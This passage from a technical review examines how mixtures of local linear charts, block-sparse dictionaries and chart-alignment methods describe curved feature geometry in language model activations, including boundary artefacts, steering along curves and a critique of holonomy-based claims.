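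The k-means errors that Shafran and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of intrinsic dimension. The error falls only slightly between 1,000 and 32,000 centres, and by the rate that Canas and colleagues derived, this corresponds to a dimension of roughly 21 to 28, depending on the layer. The rate strictly applies to smooth, noiseless data and many centres, and noise would inflate the estimate, but the result doesn't suggest that ten axes are enough.

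The best reply is that local axes can represent features that the centres miss, as they apparently did for the answer's position in multiple-choice questions. In the weekday sentences, a centre for every pairing of day and hour would take 7 × 22 = 154 components. Because clock time varies mostly along one direction, seven components, each with an hour axis, would do nearly as well.

The drawback is that the mixture stores the hour axis seven times, and nothing marks the copies as the same feature. Comparing subspaces could reveal them. If hours add to days, the same direction should lie in all seven subspaces, so searching for shared directions across a large mixture would be a useful test of the additive model.

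### Adding up several mixtures

The most direct repair is to let several mixtures each contribute a part:

x = Σ (μⱼ + Wⱼzⱼ) + ε, with the sum over the mixtures j.

Here μⱼ and Wⱼ are the centre and axes of the component selected from mixture j. With three mixtures of eight components each, 24 charts cover all 512 combinations, and each chart belongs to one feature. In 1994, Hinton and Zemel described a version of this model without axes, known as cooperative vector quantization.

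The difficulty is now inference rather than storage. Once x is known, the picks depend on each other, because the other mixtures must account for whatever part of x one mixture leaves out. Computing exact responsibilities therefore requires comparing all 512 combinations. The usual shortcuts either treat the picks as independent or update one mixture at a time while keeping the others fixed. Both can settle on a poor division of the activation among the mixtures.

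Every mixture also contributes to every activation, so a feature that is usually absent needs an extra component at zero. Without one, the centres have no definite location, because adding a vector to all the centres of one mixture and subtracting it from all those of another leaves the total unchanged. That would undermine the use of centres as steering targets.

Fel and colleagues tried a simpler fix on their sums of known shapes. They took the subspaces from an ordinary fitted mixture, chose the few that best fitted each activation, and solved for its positions in all of them jointly, with an optional round of further training. Recovery rose from 38% to 88%. Evidently the mixture had learned useful subspaces, and the main problem was its rule for combining them. They call the fix a heuristic because it contradicts the model used to fit the subspaces, and they leave a properly additive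 version to future work. Nobody seems to have fitted an additive version to a language model.

### Finding the subspace first

One can also isolate a single feature before fitting any charts. If the feature's subspace is nearly perpendicular to the others, projecting an activation onto it removes most of what the other features contribute. In 4,096 dimensions, projecting a random vector of length one onto a three-dimensional subspace leaves a length of about 0.03. The sum of fifty such vectors leaves about 0.19, which is tolerable for a curve of radius one. Real features don't point in random directions, though, and related ones may overlap much more.

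Both known ways of finding the subspace have worked on language models. Engels and colleagues did it without labels, by grouping sparse autoencoder latents. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses labelled examples. The method looks for a function f of the concept's value z, together with weights w and a constant b, that

minimise the average of (f(z) − w·x − b)²,

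with f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and with penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions. It then finds further functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Regressing the activations on each function gives a direction uₖ, and the feature's shape is the curve or surface Σ uₖfₖ(z).

Modell applied this to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Steering along the fitted curve for time changed the release years the model gave. After a suitable rotation, five of the functions for time roughly separated the decades. For location, 32 functions picked out many individual states.

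Location is a good candidate for charts because it has an intrinsic dimension of two, while a flat model with all 32 directions would need 32 coordinates. Within the subspace those directions span, charts with two axes each could follow the surface, and the number of charts would not multiply because no other features would be present. Modell used smooth functions instead, and Engels and colleagues only examined the projected points, so charts inside such a subspace remain untested.

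This approach handles one concept at a time, and Modell's version requires someone to know the concept in advance. It also assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates probably aren't independent, because musical genres and film styles change over time, so the fitted subspace may also include some information about genre and style.

### Dictionaries of blocks

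Block-sparse dictionaries find many subspaces at once. In the simplest version from Fel and colleagues, each block g has b perpendicular directions of length one, which form the rows of D_g. The method computes a position z_g = γxD_gᵀ in every block, where γ is a learned scale, keeps the k blocks with the longest z_g, and reconstructs

x̂ = Σ z_gD_g, with the sum over the blocks kept.

This resembles the gated designs that activate several experts at once, but positions within an active block can vary freely in every direction, including negative ones. Three curves need only three blocks if each block has as many directions as its curve has embedding dimensions.

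Blocks also give a shorter code. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while naming 30 active latents out of 3,000 takes about 239. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel and colleagues found that this saving exceeded the bits needed to encode the extra coordinates in the vision model DINOv3. They also found that blocks typically used two to four dimensions even when they had 16 available. They suggest that blocks use so few because images are projections of a three-dimensional world, so the figure may not apply to text.

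Blocks can split features too. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested them on sums of known shapes, with the number of active blocks matched to the number of shapes present. The best block for each shape recovered 77% of its variance on average, compared with 36% for a sparse autoencoder and at most 65% after grouping the autoencoder's latents. Fel and colleagues' higher figures came from the best settings in a search. When a shape split, it was nearly always across two blocks that held different directions of the whole shape, rather than different stretches of it.

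Jerpelea and Ananthram don't fully understand why this happens. Making overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. But with a fixed block size of three, a block sometimes held up to three unrelated linear features, and most features in real vision models were still spread over several blocks.

The main evidence from language models is in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026). Their version adds a penalty that lets each block shrink to the number of dimensions it needs. On GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, it split features less than standard sparse autoencoders and matched or exceeded them overall with about half the training data.

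For their theory to predict that blocks work, directions from different features must have a cosine similarity below 1/(2s − 1), where s is the number of features active at once. With ten active features, the limit is 1/19. When a block has at least as many dimensions as a feature, the best solution puts the whole feature in one block.

Blocks can represent many features at once, but they are not local as charts are. A block has no centre and, like any flat model, needs as many coordinates as the feature has embedding dimensions. Each year on the helix, for example, needs three. Fitting one-axis charts to the positions inside each block would restore a single local coordinate, and the number of charts would not multiply as features are added. No published study seems to have tried this on a language model.

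## What happens to an interpretation at a chart boundary?

Every chart has a boundary, whether it covers whole activations or a single feature's subspace. Two nearly identical activations on either side of a boundary get different chart labels and unrelated coordinates, even if the network processes them the same way.

### The shape of a boundary

In k-means, the boundary between two charts is the set of points equally far from both centres. When the two squared distances are set equal, ‖x‖² cancels, as in a power diagram, so the boundary is flat. A linear router's boundaries are also flat, and the theorem Budd and colleagues proved for TopK autoencoders covers this router when K = 1. In both models every cell is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a cell stays inside it.

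In a mixture of factor analyzers, the boundary lies where the two weighted densities are equal. Taking logarithms gives

(x − μ₁)ᵀC₁⁻¹(x − μ₁) − (x − μ₂)ᵀC₂⁻¹(x − μ₂) = constant.

The quadratic terms cancel only if the two components have the same covariance. Otherwise the boundary is a quadric, such as an ellipsoid, paraboloid or hyperboloid.

A quadric boundary can usefully enclose a small patch, but it can also split a component's territory in two. In the earlier example, two long, thin ellipses, A horizontal and B vertical, cross near (3, 0), and the boundary between their territories is a hyperbola. Along the horizontal axis, A has the larger responsibility up to 2.87, B from 2.87 to 3.15, and A again beyond 3.15. An activation that moves steadily in one direction can therefore leave a chart and later re-enter it.

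### Why soft assignment acts as a switch

A mixture gives each activation a share in every component, so in principle its reconstruction changes gradually across a boundary. In thousands of dimensions, however, responsibilities tend to be very close to 0 or 1. *Fair Model-based Clustering* (2026) gives a bound for K components with equal weights and the same variance σ² in every direction. The nearest component's responsibility is at least

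1 / (1 + (K − 1)exp(−D/2σ²)),

where D is the squared distance to the second-nearest centre minus the squared distance to the nearest. With 32,000 components, the bound reaches 0.99 once D is about 30σ². A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so each of 4,096 coordinates has to contribute only 0.007σ² on average.

The paper concludes that responsibilities approach 1 as the number of dimensions grows. This holds only if the added dimensions also help separate the components. For example, two centres that differ in only six dimensions are no further apart in a 4,096-dimensional space than in a space with just those six.

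The zone in which two such components share activations is also narrow. If their centres are a distance L apart, the responsibility rises from 1% to 99% over a width of 9.2σ²/L. Suppose the centres differ by σ in each of 4,096 coordinates. Then L is 64σ and the zone is 0.14σ wide, about 0.2% of the distance between the centres. An activation with a responsibility of 0.999 could be only 0.11σ from the boundary, so a high responsibility doesn't mean the activation is well inside its chart.

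The probability that a mixture assigns to each chart may not be trustworthy either. A mixture of factor analyzers treats everything its axes miss as independent noise in each coordinate. If a missed feature moves hundreds of coordinates together, the mixture counts one piece of evidence hundreds of times. *The interplay of signal-to-noise ratio and variance misspecification in Gaussian mixtures* (2026) describes hard assignment as the limit of fitting a mixture whose assumed noise shrinks to zero while the real noise stays the same. Ignoring correlations in the noise probably also pushes a mixture toward hard assignment.

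In their localization tests, Shafran and colleagues didn't blend components at all. They used only the most likely one for each activation.

### One point, two descriptions

Four one-axis charts on the unit circle illustrate the effect of a switch between charts. The right-hand chart is centred at (0.900, 0) and has a vertical axis. The top chart is centred at (0, 0.900) and has a horizontal axis that points left, so that both coordinates increase anticlockwise. The point at 45 degrees, (0.707, 0.707), lies on the boundary between them.

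| | Right-hand chart | Top chart |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | +0.707 | −0.707 |
| Reconstruction | (0.900, 0.707) | (0.707, 0.900) |
| Distance from the true point | 0.193 | 0.193 |

The two reconstructions lie 0.27 apart, which is more than the error of either. An equal blend of them, (0.804, 0.804), cuts the error from 0.193 to 0.137. Blending can't reduce the error much further because both reconstructions lie outside the circle. With eight charts, blending helps less, cutting the error from 0.051 to 0.047.

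Blending the coordinates would be a mistake. The average of +0.707 and −0.707 is 0, which is the coordinate of each chart's center, and both centers are 45 degrees away from the point.

Each doubling of the number of charts divides the jump in the reconstruction by about eight, and with eight charts the jump is 0.039. But the coordinate still jumps from one end of its range to the other at every boundary, and each doubling also doubles the number of boundaries.

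The switch is fairly abrupt even in two dimensions. If four equally weighted Gaussians have the same centres and variances as these arcs, a point at 40 degrees already has a 97% probability of belonging to the right-hand chart.

### Labels and coordinates that don't carry over

Moving from 44 to 46 degrees on this circle changes the chart label and takes the coordinate from +0.695 to −0.695. In the mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted, a similar step would replace the label and all ten coordinates. Someone comparing two prompts could easily conclude that the network represents them differently when they only fall on different sides of a boundary.

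The easiest remedy is to report the runner-up chart as well. Distance to the boundary is a better guide to when this matters than responsibilities are, since the runner-up's share is usually close to zero. For the equal, round components above, that distance is D/2L. Reporting both charts gives readers a second description to read, in different coordinates. An activation may also be close to several boundaries, in which case two charts aren't enough.

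Coordinates with the same number in different charts are unrelated, so "coordinate 3 is high" means nothing unless the chart is named. Averaging coordinate 3 over a data set, or training one probe on the coordinates from all charts, mixes unrelated quantities.

Activations where two charts overlap have coordinates in both, which can be used to work out a translation between the charts. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, for example, requires neighbouring clusters to share at least 256 activations. But wider charts fit less well. Extending each of the four arcs by 10 degrees at both ends puts 22% of the circle in two charts and roughly doubles each chart's mean squared error, from 0.0077 to 0.0165.

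Local pieces can be related to each other. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. As the model reads, its predictions come to match the distribution, and its activations for different means lie along a curve. The researchers trained a linear probe for each of nine means from 300 to 700. A probe trained at one end of the curve didn't work at the other, so it takes several probes to cover the curve. But neighbouring probes point in similar directions, and the researchers could approximate the probe for a mean of 350 by interpolating between others.

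The labels put these probes in order. Nothing in a mixture's likelihood makes neighbouring charts align their axes, so getting the same continuity from charts would require labelled values or an extra term in the training objective.

### Boundaries that come from the data

Because data density affects chart size, a boundary between 1989 and 1990 may reflect only how often the training text mentions each year. Fitting the mixture to different text could move the boundary even if the network stayed the same. A real change of concept can also fall in the middle of a chart.

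Boundaries can also move when the text stays the same. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) distinguishes two ways this happens in clustering. "Jumping" means the algorithm reaches a very different solution because of symmetry in the data or a different starting point. "Jittering" means a boundary shifts slightly within a dense region when the sample changes.

A continuous curve is prone to both. An evenly filled circle is an extreme case, because rotating all the cuts gives an equally good solution. *Clustering Stability* (2010) shows that, with unlimited data, an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution is perfectly stable if there is a single best solution and unstable if there are several. Collecting more activations would therefore never determine where to cut such a circle.

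The starting point also affects the fit in real mixtures. Shafran and colleagues got centres that were 108 apart on average when they started from k-means and 144 apart when they started from randomly chosen activations, so the two fits can't have had the same set of centres. They didn't report how far boundaries move between repeated runs of the same method, which would be more useful to know.

The natural remedy for arbitrary chart boundaries is to fit the mixture several times and record how often two activations share a component. Suppose each run places four equal charts on the circle at a random rotation. Two points 10 degrees apart then share a chart in 89% of runs, and two points 45 degrees apart in 50%. These frequencies recover distance along the curve. For seven tight clusters and seven components, each frequency would be close to either 0 or 1, so repeated fits could also help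 distinguish a curve from a row of clusters.

Each large mixture needs a considerable amount of training data, 100 million activations. Stability also doesn't prove that a division is right. *Clustering Stability* points out that stability depends on whether there is one best solution for the chosen number of clusters, not on whether that number is correct.

### Steering from one chart to another

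The obvious way to steer between charts is to move the activation in a straight line between their centres. On the circle with four charts, the line between neighbouring centres comes within 0.64 of the middle of the circle, and the line between opposite centres passes through it.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured how this affects the output of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each path by the total difference between the model's predictions and those it makes without steering, so a lower score is better.

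| Concept | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the predictions change in the natural way. The paths they found were closer to the curve than straight lines were, although the match was fairly loose when the feature was age.

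Leaving the curve can also have unintended effects. When Sarfati and colleagues steered in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions passed through 500 with far too wide a spread. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value. The problem probably varies between concepts. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) compared distances along the data with straight-line distances and found that distortion varied by concept. Their nonlinear steering method outperformed a linear one most where the distortion was strong.

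Shafran and colleagues also steered in a straight line, but their test couldn't reveal this problem because the prompt "I think that" doesn't place the activation at any particular position on the target concept's curve.

The remedy is to follow the curve, but Sarfati and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues both needed labelled activations to fit their curves. With charts alone, one could move along a chart's axis to its edge and switch to the next chart. On the circle, this path reaches a radius of 1.14 with four charts before jumping by 0.27. With eight charts, it reaches 1.05 and jumps by 0.04. This method would work well with enough charts, but a fitted mixture doesn't provide the information needed to tell which chart comes next or which direction in each chart follows the curve.

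### A lesson from models of the brain

Neuroscientists have dealt with boundary artefacts for years. A recurrent switching linear dynamical system describes the activity of many neurons as a point moving through a space of a few dimensions. Flat boundaries divide the space into cells, and each cell has its own linear rule for the next position:

xₜ = Aₛxₜ₋₁ + bₛ + noise,

where s is the cell. Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, explain that near a boundary such a model may oscillate between two rules that push the point in different directions.

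In a simulation with 50 neurons, the underlying system had a clockwise and an anticlockwise rotation that merged smoothly along a line. The switching model misplaced this boundary, and its simulated motion flickered between the two rotations near it. The underlying system didn't flicker, so someone who trusted the model would have described a behaviour that didn't exist.

Their replacement keeps the linear rules but blends them, with weights

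πⱼ(x) ∝ exp(wⱼ·φ(x)/τ).

Here φ(x) can include nonlinear functions of position, which allows curved boundaries. The temperature τ sets how gradually the model changes from one rule to another. As τ approaches zero, the model switches abruptly between rules, and at very high values it weights all the rules equally. Fitting the model estimates τ along with the other parameters. On the simulated neurons, this model recovered both the boundary and the points where the motion stops.

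Hu and colleagues then re-examined an earlier finding from the hypothalamus of a mouse. The original researchers had used a switching model to find a line of states in which activity barely changes, and had linked this line to aggression. The smoothed model, fitted to 104 neurons, also gave the line a high probability, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of hard boundaries. Any conclusion drawn from charts would be worth checking in the same way.

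The smoothed model needs smaller time steps, and its memory use grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is hard to fit with more than three. These problems probably wouldn't carry over to activations. The model uses the memory to average over hidden positions that it has to infer, whereas researchers can read activations directly. One could smooth an existing mixture by raising each responsibility to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. In the example with centres 64σ apart, τ = 50 would widen the shared zone from 0.14σ to about 7σ.

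But someone would then have to choose τ, and too high a value would blend unrelated charts. Within the wider zone, the reconstruction is also no longer a linear function of the activation, so it loses the simple description that made charts attractive.

### Points where no chart fits

Some points may have no good chart. On a smooth manifold of dimension d, the number of data points within a small distance r of any point grows like r^d, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line with slope d. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) checked whether this holds around every token's input embedding (the vector that represents the token before the first layer) in four language models. A significant change in slope means that the area around a token is either singular, with no smooth shape, or very sharply curved.

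The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B. That is about one token in a thousand, the same as the significance level. If the counts aren't corrected for multiple testing, chance alone would produce nearly as many rejections. But the smallest p-value in each model was below one in a million, so at least a few of these tokens are probably irregular.

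In plots of Mistral's embeddings, the irregularity at the token "ember" appears to be a sharp tip, and those at ":" and "ly" appear to be pinch points, like the joins in a chain of sausages. Robinson and colleagues suspect that some irregularities come from words with several meanings or roles, such as "monitor".

A mixture can fit some of these shapes, since it doesn't require the data to form a manifold. Components A and B in the earlier example would fit two crossing lines well, although the label at the crossing would be arbitrary. A sharp tip is harder to fit because it looks the same at every scale, so shrinking the patch never makes the tip flatter relative to the patch's size.

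The number of axes is also hard to choose. At small distances, the middle half of the estimated dimensions ranged from 20 to 531 in GPT-2 and from 9 to 220 in Mistral. If activations in later layers vary as much, no single number of axes will suit every chart.

It isn't clear whether singularities in the input embeddings persist in the deeper layers that the mixtures describe. Robinson and colleagues prove that longer contexts can't permanently remove singularities from the space of token sequences, and that under certain conditions singularities can reach the model's output. But they tested only input embeddings. Their test can reject a smooth shape but never confirm one, so passing it proves little. They also predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, and leave that to future experiments.

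You can't tell from the responsibilities alone that no chart fits an activation, as the earlier point (50, 50) showed. Reporting the reconstruction error with the chart label helps, but someone has to choose the largest acceptable error.

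## Can charts be joined into one description?

The charts in a fitted mixture have unaligned coordinates, but several methods from the early 2000s rotate and shift the charts until their coordinates agree. These methods can describe an open curve with a single coordinate, but a closed loop has to be cut or given a second coordinate. The main attempt on language models measured how well neighbouring charts agree, and its results don't support the conclusion drawn from them that no global dictionary fits.

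### Joining two arcs

In the unit circle example, the top chart's axis could point right instead of left, since the likelihood is the same whichever way an axis points. Its coordinate would then fall as one moves anticlockwise, while the right-hand chart's coordinate rises. If each chart extends 10 degrees past the boundary at 45 degrees, both charts describe the points between 35 and 55 degrees. We can use these shared points to translate between the charts. Flipping the sign of the top chart's coordinate and adding 1.414 gives the right-hand chart's coordinate.

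| Angle | Right-hand chart | Top chart | Top chart, flipped and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35° | 0.574 | 0.819 | 0.595 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 55° | 0.819 | 0.574 | 0.841 |

The two charts now agree exactly at the boundary and to within 0.022 elsewhere in the overlap. A single coordinate runs from −0.707 at −45 degrees to 2.121 at 135 degrees without a noticeable jump. For charts with several axes, a rotation or reflection replaces the flip.

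### Aligning many charts

Roweis, Saul and Hinton, in *Global Coordination of Local Linear Models* (2001), aligned the charts of a mixture of factor analyzers while fitting it. Each chart k gets a linear map from its local position z to a shared position g:

g = Aₖz + κₖ.

If two charts both have an appreciable responsibility for a data point, their maps should send it to the same g. Training therefore tries to

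maximise Σ log p(x) − λ Σ KL(Q(g, k | x) ‖ p(g, k | x)).

The first sum is the usual log-likelihood. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. p(g, k | x) is the probability of shared position g and chart k for the point x. Q is the closest distribution in which g has a single peak and doesn't depend on the chart. If two charts send x to different places, they produce two peaks, which no such Q can match, so the penalty rises. Because the axes within a chart can rotate freely, a very small λ aligns the charts without lowering the likelihood.

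The researchers fitted 64 charts with two shared coordinates to 2,000 video frames of one person's face. Moving across the shared plane changed the pose and expression smoothly, though they had rotated the plane by hand to line up with those two qualities. Training needed a good starting point, so they took the initial shared positions from locally linear embedding, which computes them without any charts. They held these positions fixed for 30 to 100 rounds and usually let them change for only another 5 to 10. Much of the alignment may therefore have come from locally linear embedding.

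Teh and Roweis, in *Automatic Alignment of Local Representations* (2002), align a mixture after fitting it. The shared position of a point is the average of the charts' answers, weighted by responsibility:

y = Σ Rₖ(x)(Lₖẑₖ + lₖ).

The method finds weights that rebuild each data point from its nearest neighbours, then chooses the maps Lₖ and shifts lₖ so that the same weights rebuild the point's shared coordinates as closely as possible. Sending every point to the same place would do this perfectly, so the shared coordinates must also have variance 1 and be uncorrelated. This gives an eigenvalue problem, which needs no starting guess and can't get stuck in a poor solution.

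The size of this problem is the number of charts times one more than the number of axes per chart, regardless of the number of activations. It is 352,000 for the largest mixtures that Shafran and colleagues fitted. The published tests were much smaller. In one, 14 charts with two axes each unrolled an S-shaped sheet into a plane. In another, 50 charts fitted to handwritten eights gave three shared coordinates, which appeared to describe slant, width and the relative size of the two loops.

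Aligning charts after they are fitted can't repair a badly fitted one. Roweis and colleagues give an example in which noise has turned one chart's axis across the curve instead of along it. That chart has no coordinate for position along the curve, and no rotation or shift can add one. Other features in the same activation could also turn a chart's axis across the curve.

Brand (2003), in *Charting a manifold*, addresses this by encouraging neighbouring charts to span similar subspaces, which keeps a noisy chart roughly parallel to the surface. The axes themselves don't have to match at this stage. Brand then joins the charts by choosing maps that

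minimise Σ pₖ(x)pⱼ(x)‖gₖ(x) − gⱼ(x)‖², with the sum over data points and pairs of charts.

Here pₖ(x) is chart k's responsibility for x, and gₖ(x) is the shared position that chart k gives x. Brand exactly solves the special case in which every data point has its own chart, but the joining step also works for an ordinary fitted mixture.

Zhang and Zha, in *Principal Manifolds and Nonlinear Dimension Reduction via Local Tangent Space Alignment* (2004), join local charts without using a mixture. They fit a flat patch to the nearest neighbours of each data point, then look for positions in a shared coordinate system that a linear map can match to each patch's local coordinates. This requires solving an eigenvalue problem that grows with the number of data points, and the method gives no probabilities.

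For activations, Teh and Roweis's method looks the most practical. The penalties of Roweis and colleagues and of Brand act on points that two charts share. When responsibilities are very close to 0 or 1, pₖ(x)pⱼ(x) is almost zero everywhere, so these penalties do little to align the charts. Teh and Roweis's neighbour weights can link two charts even if every activation belongs to only one chart, as long as some activations have neighbours across the boundary. One would still have to first identify which charts belong to a single feature.

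### Shapes that close on themselves

On the circle with four charts, each join adds another 1.414 to the coordinate. At −45 degrees, the coordinate starts at −0.707 and reaches 4.95 after a full turn, and no choice of shifts removes this gap of 5.66. If the charts can be flipped and shifted but not shrunk, the best least-squares fit folds the ring flat. The coordinate then rises through two charts and falls through the other two, so nearly every value belongs to two different points.

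No continuous method can give every point on a circle a different number. Suppose f assigns one number to each point and varies continuously. Let d be the value of f at a point minus its value at the opposite point. After half a turn, the two points have swapped places and d has changed sign, so d must have been zero somewhere on the way, where two opposite points have the same coordinate. A classical theorem extends this to higher dimensions. For example, any continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. The limit applies to a ring of months or a sphere of night-sky objects, but not to an open curve such as the years.

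One way round the limit is to cut the shape. *LDLE* (2021) drops the link between two patches that are neighbours in the data but have landed far apart in the flat picture, and lists the points on both sides of the cut. *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) does the same and calls the list "gluing instructions". For the circle, the list would match 4.95 with −0.707, which are the same point. To straighten a trefoil, a closed loop tied in a knot, Brand cut it by hand, removing some points. The method then gave a single coordinate that increased steadily along the loop.

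Adding a second dimension avoids having to cut a loop. Teh and Roweis fitted 30 one-axis charts to a trefoil and aligned them in two dimensions, which gave a ring. For weekdays or months, a second shared coordinate seems worth adding because it keeps neighbors such as Sunday and Monday together.

One can also keep several charts but make each as large as possible. The method in *Topologically-Informed Atlas Learning* starts with many small charts and merges two only if their overlap is in one piece and contains no long loop. Two half-circles that overlap at both ends stay separate because their overlap is in two pieces. The method produced two charts for a sphere, four for a torus and two for a person's walking cycle. These charts can bend, so an atlas of flat charts would need more.

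### Do neighbouring charts agree in Llama?

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, by Hossein Javidnia, measured agreement between charts at layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using about 200,000 activations from encyclopedia articles, web pages and code. The charts were 128 clusters with 32 principal axes each. Javidnia dropped the links between neighbouring clusters that had too few activations near their boundary. The largest connected group that remained had 90 clusters and 84 independent loops.

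For each linked pair of charts u and v, Javidnia computed two maps from u's coordinates to v's. The fitted map Q is based on activations near the boundary, those whose two nearest centres are u and v. A regression predicts these activations' coordinates in v from their coordinates in u, and Q is the rotation or reflection closest to the resulting map. The reference map P depends only on the charts' axes. It is the rotation or reflection closest to BᵥᵀBᵤ, where the columns of Bᵤ and Bᵥ are the axes of u and v.

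Shearing is the disagreement between these maps,

‖Q − P‖ / (2√32),

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 0 if the maps agree and 1 if they always point in opposite directions. The mean was 0.20, which is what one would get if the two maps sent every direction to places 23 degrees apart.

Holonomy is what remains after going round a loop of charts. Crossing a boundary with Q and returning with P leaves a rotation, g = PᵀQ. Multiplying these rotations around the loop gives h, and the score is

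‖h − I‖ / √64.

A score of 0 means that nothing remains, while unrelated directions score about 1. The mean was 0.55, equivalent to turning every direction by 46 degrees.

As a control, Javidnia replaced each chart's axes with random ones. Median shearing rose from 0.21 to 0.64 and mean holonomy from 0.55 to 1.00. The real axes of neighbouring charts therefore agree much better than chance. But the control doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement comes from the model or the method, and there are several reasons to suspect the method.

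All of the shearing comes from the part of the activations that u's 32 axes miss. If the activations near a boundary lay entirely within those axes, the regression would return BᵥᵀBᵤ, apart from a slight shrinkage, and Q would equal P. Javidnia acknowledges that the results depend on the choice of reference map.

As published, the regression also has no constant term. In the two-arc example, both coordinates are near 0.707 at the boundary, so a fit without a constant would multiply by about +1 and miss the reversal. Reversing one axis out of 32 gives a shearing score of 0.18, so this omission alone might explain much of the average.

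Noise also adds to the disagreement. At one boundary that Javidnia examined in detail, shearing fell from 0.074 to 0.040 when the sample grew from 256 activations to 2,736. Dropping the boundaries with poorly determined maps lowered mean holonomy to 0.46 but left only 17 loops.

Another problem with the holonomy score is that it depends on arbitrary choices of axes, because each g in the product is written in the axes of a different chart. Suppose charts have two axes and a loop has two leftover rotations of 20 degrees. The rotations add up to 40 degrees, but reversing one axis in one of the charts makes them cancel. The paper proves that its score is unaffected by a different kind of coordinate change, but the proof doesn't cover this one.

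The score may add little information beyond shearing. If the disagreements at different boundaries were unrelated, a loop of four boundaries with average shearing would score about 0.54. That is almost exactly the observed mean, although the paper doesn't report how long its loops were.

### Directions that carry across charts

Javidnia (2026), in *Semantic Sections*, proposes a replacement for the single global direction. A semantic section is a family of local directions, one per chart, that agree when the maps between charts carry them across boundaries. Let sᵤ and sᵥ be directions of length one in neighbouring charts, and T the map from u to v. The mismatch is the smaller of

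‖Tsᵤ − sᵥ‖ and ‖Tsᵤ + sᵥ‖,

since a direction and its opposite count as the same.

Javidnia started with 32 axes in each of 16 charts, or 512 directions per model. The search carried each direction outwards for up to eight steps, averaged the results where different routes met, and removed charts whose mismatch exceeded 0.25. After merging near-duplicates, Javidnia sorted the families into four types. A "globalizable" family contains at least one loop, and its direction is nearly unchanged after being carried around it. In a "twisted" family, the direction agrees across each boundary but is noticeably rotated after a loop. A "tree-local" family has no loops, and the rest are "fragile".

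| Model | Globalizable | Twisted | Tree-local | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14 | 4 | 8 | 40 |

About 70% of the families were fragile. The tree-local ones mean little, because any direction can spread along a chain of charts if there is no second route to check it against. One such family in Qwen had a mismatch of practically zero across 15 charts, and 192 of the 512 starting directions led to it.

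Llama's results also fall close to the cutoff between globalizable and twisted, which is a loop mismatch of 0.35, or about 20 degrees. Its only globalizable family was rotated by 18 degrees after going around the loop, and its only twisted family by 22. Slightly different thresholds could leave Llama with no globalizable families.

Gemma provides the best evidence that some directions stay consistent across many charts. Its largest globalizable family covered 23 charts and nine loops, with an average rotation of about 13 degrees. Unrelated directions would give a far larger rotation, but the search had already removed the charts that matched worst.

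Javidnia's main argument is that these families don't look like single directions. Of the 1,221 pairs of local directions in Gemma's 14 globalizable families, only 20% had a cosine similarity above 0.3, under 3% were above 0.5, and none were above 0.7. Javidnia contrasts this with "perfect" recovery by semantic sections, but the sections were bound to score 100% because two directions counted as the same feature if they belonged to the same section.

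Low similarity has at least two other explanations. The directions of a single curve can differ greatly. On a circle with eight charts, for example, the axes of charts a quarter-turn apart are perpendicular, even though all eight axes lie in one plane. The search may also have drifted from one feature to another, since a map that always returns a rotation or reflection gives every direction a full-length counterpart in the next chart, even if that chart contains nothing similar. Checking which texts each local direction responds to, or steering with the directions, could distinguish these explanations. Javidnia leaves the connection to the model's behaviour for future work.

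### Does holonomy rule out a global dictionary?

Javidnia concludes that where going around a loop of charts leaves a rotation, features are better described as sections than as entries in one global dictionary. But all 128 charts lie in the same 3,072-dimensional space, so one can compare their directions without maps between charts. A shared dictionary could include every axis of every chart with only 4,096 directions, far fewer than an ordinary sparse autoencoder has. The leftover rotation, called holonomy, can show at most that no single set of 32 coordinates works consistently in every chart.

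A sphere shows the difference. An arrow starts on the equator, pointing north, and moves to the pole without turning. Still without turning, it moves down to the equator along a line of longitude a quarter of the way round from the first, then back along the equator to its starting point. It now points along the equator, 90 degrees from its original direction.

*Vector Diffusion Maps and the Connection Laplacian* proves that matching the axes of neighbouring flat patches as closely as possible approximates carrying an arrow across a smooth surface without turning it. Under Javidnia's cutoff, a direction carried this way around a loop enclosing as little as 3% of a sphere's area would count as twisted. But the sphere is one coherent feature, and a single flat model with three axes contains it exactly.

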